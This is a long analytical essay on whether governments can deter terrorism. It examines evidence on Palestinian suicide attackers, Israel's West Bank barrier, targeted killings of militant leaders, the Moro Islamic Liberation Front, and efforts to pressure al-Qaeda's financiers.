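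Israel also affected the dismay, mostly by making it worse. The would-be attackers named the occupation as a strong motive more often than anything else, and every organizer said that Israeli actions during the uprising were the main reason young people volunteered. A political settlement may ease it. In Lebanon, militant groups joined power-sharing governments after the civil war ended in 1990, and suicide bombings stopped for a time (Martin, 2023, *Preventing Suicide Attacks by Terrorists*). It is hard to say how much of this was due to the end of the war and how much to the seats in government, because they came together.

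There is much less evidence that any state has changed an attacker's certainty that he is right or his expectation of paradise. It isn't obvious how much difference that would make. Only two of the organizers thought paradise or love of martyrdom was volunteers' main motive, and a Hamas organizer said religion reinforced an essentially nationalist motive. Many of the would-be attackers rated paradise highly, but always alongside something else, so a man who stopped believing in the reward might still want revenge.

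The diagram also leaves out people who never really wanted to take part. Majed was 18, from a well-to-do family, and preparing to study abroad when a local Hamas commander asked him to carry out an attack. He disliked the idea but "did not know how to say no", so he agreed and hoped to leave town first. The commander moved faster than he expected, and within weeks the group had filmed Majed reading a will that the commander had written. He would have been next in line if he had not been arrested a day later. Some organizers regarded the film as a contract that the candidate could no longer back out of.

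Majed said yes because he was afraid of looking like a coward to someone he knew, not because of any of the four beliefs. He needed a way out that would not shame him, and an argument about theology or a promise of reform would not have helped him much.

### Obstacles that changed an attacker's mind

Merari thought security measures sometimes provided such a way out. In the press interview he said that any obstacle on the way to the target makes the attacker more likely to change his mind, because a person who is wavering needs an excuse that lets him keep his self-respect.

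Two of the cases fit this well. Ramzi and his guide reached a village on the Israeli border and could not find a taxi to Tel Aviv. While they waited, Ramzi decided to go home. Another candidate, Jamal, was hiding with his partner in a village mosque because the Israeli army had imposed a curfew. The two barely knew each other, but they began to talk and admitted that they were frightened and worried about their families. They called the organizer to say they were giving up. The organizer asked them to continue but then accepted their decision.

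Whether this is deterrence depends on how strictly one defines the word. Jamal did not say that he expected the attack to fail, so the curfew did not deter him by denial, and nobody had threatened to punish him for continuing. The delay gave his fear time to grow. An obstacle can therefore stop some attackers even if it could not physically have kept them out, and it need not be a security measure, as Ramzi's missing taxi shows.

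The effect is also unreliable. Merari and colleagues suggest that Ramzi might have gone through with the attack if a taxi had been waiting. Organizers also planned for obstacles along the way, telling attackers who could not reach Israel to come back and wait for another chance, and those already inside to find a different target.

### Did security prevent attacks or move them?

The largest test of physical security against suicide bombing is the barrier that Israel began building between itself and the West Bank in mid-2002. Most of it is a fence with sensors, flanked by ditches and patrol roads, but some stretches are concrete wall. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) studied its effects in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, using Israeli security service records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011, including 125 suicide bombings.

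Suicide bombings in Israel fell steeply after 2002. They were already very rare by early 2005, when about half the barrier was complete, and there were none in the last years of the study. In the peak years, they made up less than 5 percent of attacks but caused more than half of the deaths. Perry and colleagues also compared attacks of all kinds in each quarter with the period before construction. Excluding the stretch around Jerusalem, they estimated that attacks fell by 1.33 standard deviations immediately and by 1.91 in the long term, where a change of 0.8 counts as large.

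Around Jerusalem, attacks rose in the long run, by 3.17 on the same scale. The barrier there had gaps, and about 250,000 Palestinians living in and around the city could move freely between the city, Israel and the West Bank. Davis and Jenkins had drawn a similar distinction between two kinds of imperfect defense. A defense with gaps may deter nobody, because attackers can learn where the gaps are, but one that catches people at random can deter many, even if it misses many of them, because no one can plan around it.

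Perry and colleagues attribute the fall to the barrier and the patrols and checkpoints that came with it, and say that other events probably did not cause it. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because suicide bombings began to fall before any section of the barrier was working. They read the early fall as a benefit of construction, but the Israeli army had also launched a large offensive in West Bank cities at nearly the same time, in the spring of 2002. Israel's security service argued that the barrier freed its forces to go after plotters before they set out, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence. We cannot tell from the falling number of attacks how many organizers decided not to try and how many Israel had locked up. The organizers' remarks about curfews and access suggest that some did decide not to try.

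The Washington Institute reported that groups in the northern West Bank began sending attackers on long detours to places where the fence was unfinished, which gave Israeli forces more time to intercept them. But Perry and colleagues found little sign that attacks moved elsewhere overall. If organizers had switched to nearer targets, attacks on Israelis inside the West Bank should have risen, but they fell. In some places, attacks shifted toward opportunistic violence that needed less planning. Israel had discouraged suicide bombing without removing the wish to attack. Martin notes that terrorism in Israel continued and even increased while suicide bombing became uncommon, and that the groups responsible still operate and support violence.

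Aviation security produced a similar argument. After airlines began screening passengers and bags in the early 1970s, hijackings dropped sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler concluded that terrorists had shifted to other countries. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who also co-wrote the barrier study, replied that a group trained for one kind of attack cannot easily switch to another. The September 11 hijackers later got through the screening. A study of the period since then, summarized by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, found no support for the prediction that tighter security inside the United States would push attacks onto American targets abroad.

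More recent work has focused on how attackers choose among targets. In a University at Buffalo (2025) account of research he co-wrote, the management scientist Kyle Hunt says a plotter who learns of better airport screening might drop the attack, change the plan to get past the screening, or pick an airport without it. An announcement can therefore prevent an attack or just move it elsewhere, depending partly on how much it reveals about what remains unprotected. Security planners also use checklists to predict where attackers will strike, and one criterion is whether an attacker could reach the place without being overcome by fear. CREST's *Empirical evidence for terrorist targeting frameworks* cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether such checklists can help predict what real attackers will do.

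### The stage at which an attacker is beyond reach

People dropped out at every point between the first approach and the target. Of the seven would-be attackers whom recruiters had approached, three agreed on the spot, three took a week or two to agree, and one took four months. A Fatah organizer called Amjad had an explosive belt but nobody to wear it. One candidate agreed, asked to say goodbye to his parents and never returned. Another agreed, changed his mind that night, then offered to do it once his sick mother had recovered, and Amjad gave up on him.

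Parents could end a plan at this stage without any government involvement. Eight of the ten organizers who answered the question said they would cancel an attack at once if the family found out, because the family would do anything to stop it. Family ties may also have discouraged suicide missions in Iraq. Merari and colleagues cite research by Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman on foreigners who joined al-Qaeda there, in which 18.2 percent of those recruited by a relative volunteered for suicide missions. Among those who came through acquaintances, neighbors, activists or the internet, the figure was at least 57.8 percent.

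Fear was greatest on the way to the target, and it still stopped some attackers when they arrived. A Hamas recruit known as R.M. had backed out of a joint attack with his cousin, who went alone and died. R.M. then agreed to another mission. He was told to detonate his bomb if anyone stopped him on the way, but when a guard challenged him at the entrance to a Tel Aviv restaurant, he ran. Merari and colleagues do not know whether he would have detonated it if the guard had not been there. Another man, Nabil, was afraid all the way to his bus, but when he boarded, he entered what he described as an altered state of consciousness and tried to detonate his bomb.

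It is fair to call Nabil undeterrable once he was on the bus, but the word is too strong for most of these people a day or a month earlier. Even then, threats were not a good way to stop them. Fear, delay and family turned them back far more often than the threat of government punishment, and the only state punishment they gave as a reason was the demolition of a family home. Organizers are better targets for deterrence at the point of attack, because they do not plan to die and will hold an attacker back if they see no way for him to get through.

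How far this applies outside the Palestinian case is uncertain. During the uprising, most organizers met a recruit only two or three times because they feared detection, and they spent little of that time strengthening his resolve. Rafik complained that he got one month to prepare himself when he needed two or three months. Al-Qaeda put the September 11 hijackers through a much longer process of training and bonding, which may have left fewer of them open to second thoughts.

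Lone attackers, by contrast, have no commander or recruiter for a government to deter. Neumann (2026) describes lone attackers in Europe whose ideology is mixed with personal grievances, which makes them harder to detect and their violence harder to classify as terrorism. Most are not suicide bombers in the strict sense, but when one does intend to die, a government has to rely on physical security and on any doubts the attacker still has.

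## Does threatening leaders work?

Commanders who intend to survive send most suicide attackers on their missions. A state can threaten to kill or capture those commanders, or it can threaten the political goals they are fighting for.

Killing and capture are the more familiar threats. Jenna Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* recounts that in May 2013 President Barack Obama said targeted operations to dismantle terrorist networks would be a critical part of American strategy. The United States had carried out more than 6,700 drone strikes by January 2020, according to Lizzie Martin's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*.

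Killing a leader incapacitates him and may also deter the leaders who survive. Both effects can reduce violence, but the number of attempted attacks helps tell them apart. Frightened commanders should order fewer attacks, while commanders who have only lost a good bomb-maker may order just as many and see more fail.

### Political and military leaders

During the Second Intifada, Israel killed both the political leaders of Palestinian armed groups and the military commanders who organized their attacks. In *Assassinations*, Zussman and Zussman (2006) used Israeli share prices to compare the two kinds of killing. Terrorism had badly hurt the Israeli economy, so they reasoned that investors would buy if they expected a killing to reduce terrorism and sell if they expected it to make terrorism worse.

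Share prices rose after Israel targeted senior military leaders and fell after it targeted senior political ones. They did not react when it targeted low-ranking members. David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, two economists who later used the same data, note that the fall was larger than the rise.

This is close to a direct test of the role-by-role idea, because the targets had different jobs but the conflict and the method were the same. Grouping all senior leaders together might have canceled out the two reactions and made it look as if killing leaders makes no difference.

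But share prices only reflect what investors expected, and investors can be wrong. They may also have sold for reasons other than terrorism, such as fear that killing a politician would end negotiations or anger foreign governments. And because a price combines every expected effect, a rise after a military commander's death doesn't show whether investors thought his colleagues would be afraid or just that his group had lost a capable organizer.

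The Israeli public had similar expectations about political leaders. In March 2004 Israel killed Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder and spiritual leader of Hamas. In a newspaper poll that night, 60 percent of Israelis supported the decision, though 81 percent expected it to cause more terrorism. Many supporters evidently had reasons other than deterrence.

### Palestinian attacks after Israeli killings

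Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, compared Israeli assassinations with Palestinian attacks week by week from November 2000 to June 2004. They counted about 151 assassinations and included attacks that Israel foiled. They tested whether assassinations made commanders hold back out of fear or made their followers retaliate in anger. They also tested whether a group became too busy protecting itself to plan attacks, or lost capacity when the army combined assassinations with raids on its towns.

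Hafez and Hatfield found that Israel's assassinations had no significant effect on Palestinian violence in either direction, even when they allowed up to four weeks for a response. A smaller share of Palestinian attacks succeeded as the uprising went on, but the assassinations did not explain the decline. Hafez and Hatfield suggested looking at defensive measures instead, such as better intelligence and the West Bank barrier.

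Israel retaliated in all but 15 of the 191 weeks studied, and this steadiness makes deterrence hard to detect. A commander who knew that Israel might kill him at any time would have been just as afraid in a week when it killed nobody. Comparing weeks would then show no difference, even if the policy as a whole deterred him.

*The Shape of Things to Come?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009) covered nearly the same period but counted Israeli deaths and separated successful killings from failed attempts. Each successful killing was followed by about 1.1 fewer Israeli deaths in the next week. The effect disappeared over periods of two to twelve weeks.

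To find out why deaths fell, Jaeger and Paserman compared the Palestinian district where each killing took place with the other 15 districts. In the week after a killing, attackers from the same district killed about 0.19 fewer Israelis, and attackers from each of the other districts killed about 0.06 fewer. They concluded that the killings had mainly incapacitated local militants, because greater Israeli vigilance should have reduced attacks from everywhere.

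Their own figures allow for more explanations than this suggests. A reduction of 0.06 in each of 15 districts adds up to almost 0.9, so most of the first week's fall came from outside the district where the killing happened. Israeli forces may have been on higher alert, or the dead man's work may have extended beyond his district. Commanders elsewhere may also have gone into hiding for a few days, which would be deterrence, though very brief.

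The number of attempted attacks gives less support to deterrence. Jaeger and Paserman found no clear change in the number of suicide attacks, successful or not, in the two weeks after a killing. They also analyzed monthly Israeli army figures, which included attacks the army had prevented, and found that attempts rose as the previous month's killings increased from zero to about three, falling only beyond that. The data covered only 42 months, so the exact turning point is unreliable. Still, if killings frightened commanders out of attacking, one or two a month should have reduced attempts, but attempts seem to have increased.

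The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to, since deaths can fall for a week without anyone having stopped trying.

Jaeger and Paserman also found that Israel killed more people in targeted killings in the week after a suicide attack that killed Israelis, but not after one that failed. A commander could reasonably have concluded that Israel punished only successful attacks, which would have given him less reason to abandon a plot that might fail.

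### Groups that lost their leaders

Several researchers have studied whether groups in many countries survive losing a leader. In a 2009 article, Jordan checked whether each group was still active two years after the loss. She found that groups rarely collapsed and that some lasted longer than they otherwise would have, and she called removing leaders "a misguided strategy".

Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He objected that governments often target leaders at turning points, when victory or defeat is already more likely, so a victory that follows a killing might have happened anyway. He therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, assuming that luck often determines which attempts succeed. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it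 and became only slightly ill.

Johnston collected 118 attempts to kill or capture top guerrilla leaders, 46 of which succeeded, from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. The campaign was about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was about 32 points more likely to win. Insurgents also carried out fewer attacks and killed fewer people, although these differences became clear only after he adjusted for the region and the type of attempt.

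In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price studied 207 terrorist groups in 65 countries between 1970 and 2008, and 204 cases in which a government killed or captured one of their leaders. He counted a group as ended once it had gone two years without an attack. Groups that lost a leader ended at a significantly higher rate, even after he controlled for other factors. Price thinks terrorist leaders are unusually important because their groups are violent, secret and built around beliefs. He thinks drug cartels survive the loss of their bosses partly because they aren't built around beliefs.

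Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose a group loses its leader, declines for five years and then dissolves. By Jordan's test, removing the leader failed, while Price's method can count the group's end as a delayed effect. Price compares judging the policy by its short-term results to rejecting chemotherapy because of its side effects. But the longer a researcher waits, the more likely it is that something else will end the group, such as a peace agreement or the loss of a foreign sponsor.

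The studies also make different comparisons. Johnston compares successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, which is the best protection against mistaking a government's existing advantage for the effect of a killing. But his results apply to the top leaders of guerrilla movements, and he could not reliably identify the mid-level planners whom states target more often. His study is good evidence that removing a top leader can help a government win a guerrilla war, and weaker evidence about small terrorist cells.

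None of these results shows that the surviving leaders were deterred. A group can dissolve because its members are frightened, but also because they quarrel or because nobody left knows how to run it.

### Were the surviving leaders deterred?

Failed attempts to kill leaders offer a rough way to separate the effect of fear from the effect of losing a leader. A leader who has just escaped a bomb has good reason to take the threat seriously, but his group still has him. If fear were enough to restrain him, violence should also fall after failed attempts.

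Threatening leaders does not seem to work. Johnston compared years with failed attempts to remove a leader to similar years with no attempt, and found no clear effect on whether the campaign ended or who won. Jaeger and Paserman likewise found no clear change in Israeli deaths after Israel missed its target, though they had only 19 such cases. A leader who escapes might also think less of his enemy's abilities, which would offset some of the fear. Even so, these results suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing the leader rather than frightening him.

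In *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, Wilner (2010) tried to measure the effect on survivors more directly. He studied four Taliban leaders whom coalition forces killed in 2007 and 2008, and recorded every act of violence he could find in the two or three weeks before and after each death.

Mullah Dadullah, the Taliban's most senior commander in Afghanistan, was the most important of the four. In March 2007 the Afghan government freed Dadullah's brother and four other Taliban prisoners in exchange for a kidnapped Italian journalist. American forces tracked the brother to Dadullah in Pakistan and followed both men back into Afghanistan, where British commandos killed Dadullah that May.

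Wilner's totals for the four cases were as follows.

| Type of attack | Before the killings | After the killings | Share that failed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 | 42% and 48% |
| Improvised bombs, such as roadside bombs | 109 | 116 | 19% and 34% |
| Small arms and rockets | 180 | 207 | Not given |
| All three types | 332 | 352 | Not given |

After Dadullah's death, violence rose slightly overall, but the Taliban used fewer suicide bombs, which take the most skill to organize, and more of their other bombs failed. They also chose easier targets. Before his death, 11 of the 13 suicide bombings with a known target were aimed at soldiers, police or armed guards. Afterwards, only 4 of 10 were, and the rest were aimed at officials, aid workers and other civilians.

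Wilner took the failures as evidence of lost skill, and the change in weapons and targets as evidence that the killings had affected the survivors' motivation. But a group that has lost its best planners would also use simpler weapons against easier targets, so the figures fit both explanations. Four cases and a few weeks are also very little evidence, especially since Dadullah died in May, when fighting in Afghanistan usually increases.

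Wilner's account of how Taliban leaders responded is more informative. According to a journalist he cites, they left four southern provinces and sat idle in Pakistan for several weeks. A month after Dadullah's death, the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, issued new rules. Members of the central command could no longer work in southern Afghanistan because they were too likely to die there. District commanders would take over military strategy, and the movement would discourage personality cults like Dadullah's because a hero's death demoralized his followers. Taliban members also began to suspect one another of spying, and tortured and beheaded people they accused.

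These leaders were alive and able to act, and they changed their behavior because they feared being killed. The threat deterred them from commanding in person in the south, but not from fighting the war. One possible reason, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, is that militants use spectacular attacks to draw recruits, so the gains from attacking may always seem larger to them than the risk of a targeted killing.

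The clearest case of men facing death who gave up violence comes from the West Bank. By 2007 life had become miserable for wanted members of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group linked to Fatah. An Israeli reporter whom Wilner cites found that customers left cafés when these men came in, taxis and barbers refused to serve them, and fathers would not let their daughters marry them. Hundreds joined an Israeli amnesty program that required them to hand over their weapons, renounce terrorism and accept surveillance for a trial period.

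The amnesty gave wanted men something they usually lack, a believable promise that the state would leave them alone if they stopped. The Israeli army's official criteria for targeted killing contained a weaker version of this promise. According to Hafez and Hatfield, one condition was that the target was currently planning or carrying out an attack, so a man who quit should in theory have been safe. That would have been harder to believe after Israel killed political leaders like Yassin. The amnesty is only partial evidence about leaders, because most of those who accepted it were ordinary fighters and the uprising had already subsided.

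### Leaders killed since 2016

In May 2016 an American drone killed Mullah Akhtar Mansour, Omar's successor as head of the Taliban. The United States had mostly avoided killing the movement's top leaders because it wanted them to join peace talks. Just after the strike, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will Killing Mullah Mansour Work?* drew two predictions from official statements: the Taliban would carry out fewer attacks, and Mansour's successor would be more willing to negotiate.

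The first prediction failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' follow-up, *Did Killing Mullah Mansour Work?*, cites United Nations figures showing that civilian casualties caused by anti-government forces reached a record in 2016. In the first quarter of 2017, they were 5 percent higher than in the same months of 2016, before Mansour died. The second prediction was that the Taliban would negotiate, and they did sign an agreement with the United States in February 2020, but by then Mansour had been dead for almost four years and the Americans were offering to withdraw. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

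Killing a leader can also remove the person who was restraining others. The economist Anouk Rigterink compared drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a group's leader with strikes that missed. According to Martin's summary of her research, groups tended to carry out more attacks after their leader was killed. One explanation is that a new leader has less control over his fighters, who may want more violence than he does. Rigterink's finding contradicts Johnston's, even though their methods are similar. Pakistan's militant groups may have been different from most of the guerrilla movements he studied.

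Israel's campaigns of 2024 and 2025 tested the idea on a much larger scale. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and, within days, his expected successor. Most of the group's senior commanders also died that year. Hezbollah had promised to keep firing at Israel until the war in Gaza ended, but in November it accepted a ceasefire while that war continued. It also stayed out of the twelve-day war in June 2025 between Israel and Iran, Hezbollah's main sponsor.

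This looks more like deterrence than anything in the statistical studies, because Hezbollah still had rockets and chose not to use them. But Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon, bombed much of the group's arsenal and wounded thousands of its members with exploding pagers. The new leaders may have feared for their own lives or thought another war would destroy the organization. They may also have been waiting until they were stronger, which Trager and Zagorcheva would call temporary deterrence.

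Hamas lost at least as many leaders and did not stop. Israel killed its political chief, Ismail Haniyeh, and its military commander, Mohammed Deif, in July 2024. In October it killed Yahya Sinwar, who had planned the attack of October 7, 2023, and in May 2025 it killed his brother Mohammed, who had taken over much of the command. Apart from a truce of about two months, Hamas kept fighting until the ceasefire of October 2025. Israel had said it meant to destroy Hamas, so the group's remaining leaders had little reason to think that stopping would save them.

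### Threatening political goals in the Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva tested the strategy of threatening political goals by studying the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for the Moros, the Muslims of the southern Philippines.

The MILF grew out of a split in an older separatist movement and took its name in 1984. It counts as highly motivated under Trager and Zagorcheva's standard. In 2000 the Philippine army launched an all-out offensive and captured the group's main base, Camp Abubakar, but the MILF kept fighting.

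The MILF had also helped al-Qaeda. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, it opened Camp Abubakar to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request, and three more camps for foreigners followed in the 1990s. A bomb-maker from Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian group behind the 2002 Bali bombing, trained terrorists at one of the MILF's camps. But the MILF mainly wanted self-rule for Moros, in which the United States had little stake. It condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against America.

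This let the two governments make the MILF both offers and threats. The Philippine government was negotiating with the MILF and seemed willing to accept many of its goals. The United States could stay out of the conflict, and Congress had set aside $30 million in aid for the area. If the MILF kept helping Jemaah Islamiah and al-Qaeda, it could lose the aid and be put on the American list of terrorist organizations, which would make it harder to raise money abroad. American troops might also join the war against it.

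The MILF could see what that might involve, because American and Philippine forces were already fighting Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group nearby with a few hundred members, old ties to bin Laden and a profitable kidnapping business. Between January and July 2002, about 1,300 American troops joined more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers in an operation against it. The troops killed several hundred members and pacified the island of Basilan, one of the group's strongholds, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island, Jolo. The troops rescued one of the three hostages they had hoped to free, and the other two died.

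In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It told Abu Sayyaf's members to stay out of its territory, and by 2004 it was giving intelligence and some operational support to the Philippine army against kidnapping gangs.

Trager and Zagorcheva considered this a good test for two reasons. The MILF had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it presumably had some wish to do so again. The pressure also increased suddenly after September 11, for reasons unrelated to the MILF's recent actions. They were more cautious about crediting the pressure for progress in the peace talks, which had begun years earlier and might have advanced anyway.

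The evidence up to 2005 was thin, and much of it was promises. In October 2003, almost a year after the MILF offered to help with arrests, the American ambassador was still warning it to cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Abu Sayyaf is also an imperfect comparison. If it mainly wanted ransom money, then by Trager and Zagorcheva's reasoning ordinary threats might have deterred it. The two governments tried to destroy it instead, so its survival shows the limits of force, but we can't infer from it how the group would have responded to an offer.

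### What happened to the two groups after 2005

When Trager and Zagorcheva wrote, negotiators hoped to finish a peace agreement with the MILF by mid-2006, but it took until 2014. In 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court blocked a draft agreement on Moro land, and several MILF commanders responded by attacking towns. One of them, Ameril Umbra Kato, later left the MILF to form the Bangsamoro Islamic Freedom Fighters, and parts of that group eventually declared loyalty to the Islamic State.

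In January 2015 police commandos entered an area of Mindanao where the MILF was strong and killed Zulkifli bin Hir, a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker with an American bounty. Fighters from the MILF and from Kato's group then surrounded the police, and 44 of them died. The MILF said that the police had not given it the warning that the ceasefire required. But Zulkifli, one of the region's most wanted terrorists, had been living close to the MILF's forces more than twelve years after it promised to help catch such people.

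The peace agreement survived. The Philippine Congress passed a law creating a new autonomous region in 2018, voters approved it in early 2019, and the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, became head of the interim government. The United States never put the MILF on its terrorist list.

By contrast, one of Abu Sayyaf's leaders, Isnilon Hapilon, pledged loyalty to the Islamic State in 2014. Three years later, he and a local ally seized much of Marawi, and the battle to retake the city lasted five months and killed more than 1,000 people. The MILF did not join him. It helped civilians escape the city and fought other Islamic State supporters elsewhere in Mindanao.

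Force did eventually wear Abu Sayyaf down. The army killed Hapilon in 2017, and in the following years hundreds of members surrendered, many of them in return for aid. In 2023, 21 years after the operation on Basilan, officials declared Sulu, the province that includes Jolo, free of the group.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main prediction therefore held. The MILF's leaders did not join the global jihad, even when the Islamic State gave them an opportunity in 2017. How much the threat contributed is less clear, because the MILF was getting much of what it had fought for, and that might have been enough to keep it away from the Islamic State without an American warning. The bargain restrained leaders who expected to govern the new region much more than it restrained commanders like Kato, who could leave and keep fighting.

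The MILF also has leverage. In July 2025 it stopped disarming its fighters, with about 14,000 still to go, and said the government had not delivered the support it had promised to those who had already disarmed.

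## Does threatening financiers work?

Financiers looked easier to deter than leaders. Davis and Jenkins inferred this in 2002 from what rich donors had to lose. In May 2005 Stuart Levey, the US Treasury official in charge of fighting terrorist financing, told a congressional hearing that a financier whom the government named in public could lose his property, occupation, family or social position. He said that donors who had once been willing were now "thinking twice or balking altogether" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Starving Terrorists of Money*, 2006).

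His evidence was "our reporting", meaning intelligence he did not disclose, so nobody outside the government could check how many donors had balked or why.

### Who al-Qaeda's financiers were

The best public account of al-Qaeda's money is *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (2004), by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, who were on the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. It estimates the group's income before September 11 at about $30 million a year. Bin Laden did not provide this from his own fortune, contrary to common belief. Some was diverted from Islamic charities, and the rest came through a fairly small number of fund-raisers, who collected from donors mainly in the Gulf. Only some of the donors knew where their money was going.

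Levey's argument applies to a merchant who knowingly gives to al-Qaeda. It applies less well to a professional fund-raiser, who may be as committed as a commander and have less property to lose than the merchant. It doesn't apply to someone who puts cash in a mosque's collection box for orphans, when a corrupt charity then sends part of that money to fighters. He never decided to fund al-Qaeda, so a threat can only make him give less to charity.

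### How a designation works

The government's main threat to financiers is designation, which means publicly listing them as supporters of terrorism. President Bush created the current American designation system with an executive order twelve days after September 11.

1. Officials from several agencies assemble a file on a person or organization, often from classified intelligence, and decide whether to act. In 2008 Senator Chuck Grassley complained that this often took months.
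2. The Treasury publishes the name. American banks must freeze whatever they hold for the listed person, and Americans may no longer do business with him.
3. If the case involves al-Qaeda or the Taliban, the United States asks the United Nations to list him too, which obliges other countries to freeze his assets and bar him from traveling.
4. Banks in other countries check the American list and drop him, sometimes even when their own law does not require it.

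The listed person still legally owns the frozen money, but he may not be able to use it for decades. He can go to court, but judges largely defer to the government, which can rely on evidence he may not see. The Treasury also needs only a mid-level official's signature to block an organization's assets while still investigating it.

An asset freeze stops the listed person from funding the network, but it can deter only others who see what happened to him. A punishment that comes quickly and requires little proof seems useful for deterring them because it raises the expected penalty for giving, but it can also fall on people who gave nothing.

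This seems to have happened with al-Barakaat, a money-transfer network that Somalis around the world used after their country's banks collapsed. American intelligence linked it to bin Laden, and soon after September 11 governments froze its assets and raided its offices. The FBI then went through its books with help from the United Arab Emirates but could not establish the link. After al-Barakaat's American agents sued, the government returned most of the money it had frozen in the United States.

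According to Roth and colleagues, officials had misunderstood what their intelligence could show. A "link" usually meant a shared acquaintance, a phone call or an old affiliation, and tracing money from a suspect to a terrorist group was much harder. A Somali shopkeeper who had watched the al-Barakaat raids might reasonably have doubted that obeying the law would keep him safe.

The early mistakes also made other governments less willing to act on American requests. Those governments introduced waiting periods before international freezes, which gave listed people time to move their money.

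### Did donors stop giving?

Al-Qaeda's income fell after 2001. Roth and colleagues had access to classified files but were more cautious than Levey about the reason. They wrote that donors "may have become more reluctant" to give openly for fear of being publicly listed, and that the overall effect was not clear.

Several other things happened at the same time. American and allied forces drove the Taliban from power, which ended al-Qaeda's largest expense, a subsidy to the Taliban of about $20 million a year. Police and intelligence services killed or captured several important fund-raisers, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence. In May and November 2003, al-Qaeda bombed targets inside Saudi Arabia. Saudi donations then fell, some officials said drastically. This was partly deterrence, because the Saudi government began to enforce its rules and some donors feared the police, but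 potential donors also thought worse of al-Qaeda.

Richard Barrett, who led the United Nations team that monitored al-Qaeda and the Taliban, describes a more specific sign of fear. In *Preventing the Financing of Terrorism* (2012), he writes that some fund-raisers carried a picture on their phones of themselves with a known terrorist leader, along with a message from him vouching for them, because they needed to convince donors that they were not part of a police trap. Barrett does not identify the cases, and a donor who asks for proof may still pay once he gets it. But such precautions are hard to explain unless donors feared being caught.

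Al-Qaeda also complained of a shortage of money. By early 2008 American officials were quoting an appeal by Mustafa Abu al-Yazid, a senior member of the group also known as Shaykh Sa'id. He said that hundreds of volunteers in Afghanistan wanted to carry out suicide attacks but that there was no money to equip them. If so, attackers who supposedly could not be deterred still depended on financiers, whom threats could deter.

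But Abu al-Yazid was asking for donations, which gave him a reason to exaggerate al-Qaeda's needs. He also told donors to send money only to the people responsible for finances, because doing otherwise caused disunity. That suggests some money was still arriving but going to the wrong people. The appeal is good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted more money than it had, but only weak evidence of why it was short.

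Levey made a similar mixture of claims to the Senate in April 2008. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Anti-Terrorism Financing* (2008), he said the government had disrupted and deterred many of al-Qaeda's donors. The committee's chairman, Max Baucus, asked why the Treasury had stopped publishing how much al-Qaeda money it seized. Levey replied that the figure was not a useful measure and that publishing it might tempt officials to favor visible actions over effective ones. When Baucus asked for a better measure, Levey offered to brief the committee privately and conceded that informing the public was "a little more difficult".

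He had a point about the figure, because a donor frightened into keeping his money leaves no frozen account, and a perfectly successful threat would produce no seizures. But that means seizures cannot show that threats work, and the Treasury offered no other measure that outsiders could check.

Published assessments of the overall policy differ. Basile (2004), in *Going to the Source*, judged that the first years of financial pressure had barely affected al-Qaeda's ability to operate, partly because its financiers were frugal and hid money in ordinary businesses. *Counter-Terrorist Financing*, a later policy paper, argues from the available evidence that financial controls contributed to a fall in transnational terrorism and probably to a shift toward home-grown attacks. Neither assessment separates the effect of deterring donors from the effects of arresting fund-raisers or blocking bank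 transfers.

### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

Most of the donors Levey had in mind lived in the Gulf, where the United States could name them but not arrest them. Davis and Jenkins had warned in 2002 that threats against financiers would depend on local governments.

Until the spring of 2003, most American officials considered Saudi cooperation on terrorist financing ambivalent and selective. The United States was partly to blame, because it had not made the subject a priority before September 11 and for some time afterwards gave the Saudis little intelligence they could act on. The 2003 bombings in Saudi Arabia changed Saudi policy more than any American request had. The government banned cash collections in mosques, took control of charitable donations going abroad and set up a joint investigative team with the FBI.

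The United States moved more slowly against al-Haramain, a Saudi charity that worked in at least 50 countries and spent an estimated $30 million to $80 million a year. American intelligence had connected some of its branches to terrorists since at least 1996. The American and Saudi governments froze two branches in March 2002, four more in January 2004 and five more that June, when the Saudis announced that they would dissolve the whole organization. A donor watching this could see that the risk was growing, but also that the charity had kept operating for at least eight years after American intelligence first connected some of its branches to terrorists.

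Saudi money was still reaching militants in 2005. Two months after telling the House that donors were balking, Levey told the Senate Banking Committee that private Saudi donors might be a significant source of terrorist funds, including for the insurgency in Iraq (*Money Laundering and Terror Financing Issues in the Middle East*, 2006). Both statements could be true if some donors had switched from al-Qaeda to a cause that seemed safer or more respectable. The Congressional Research Service's *Saudi Arabia* quotes a 2007 State Department report that describes Saudi donors and unregulated charities as a major source of money for extremists over the previous 25 years.

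Part of the difficulty was that the US and Saudi governments disagreed about who was a terrorist. Representative Brad Sherman pointed out at the 2005 House hearing that Saudi Arabia did not consider Hamas a terrorist organization. A Saudi who gave to Hamas therefore had little to fear from his own police.

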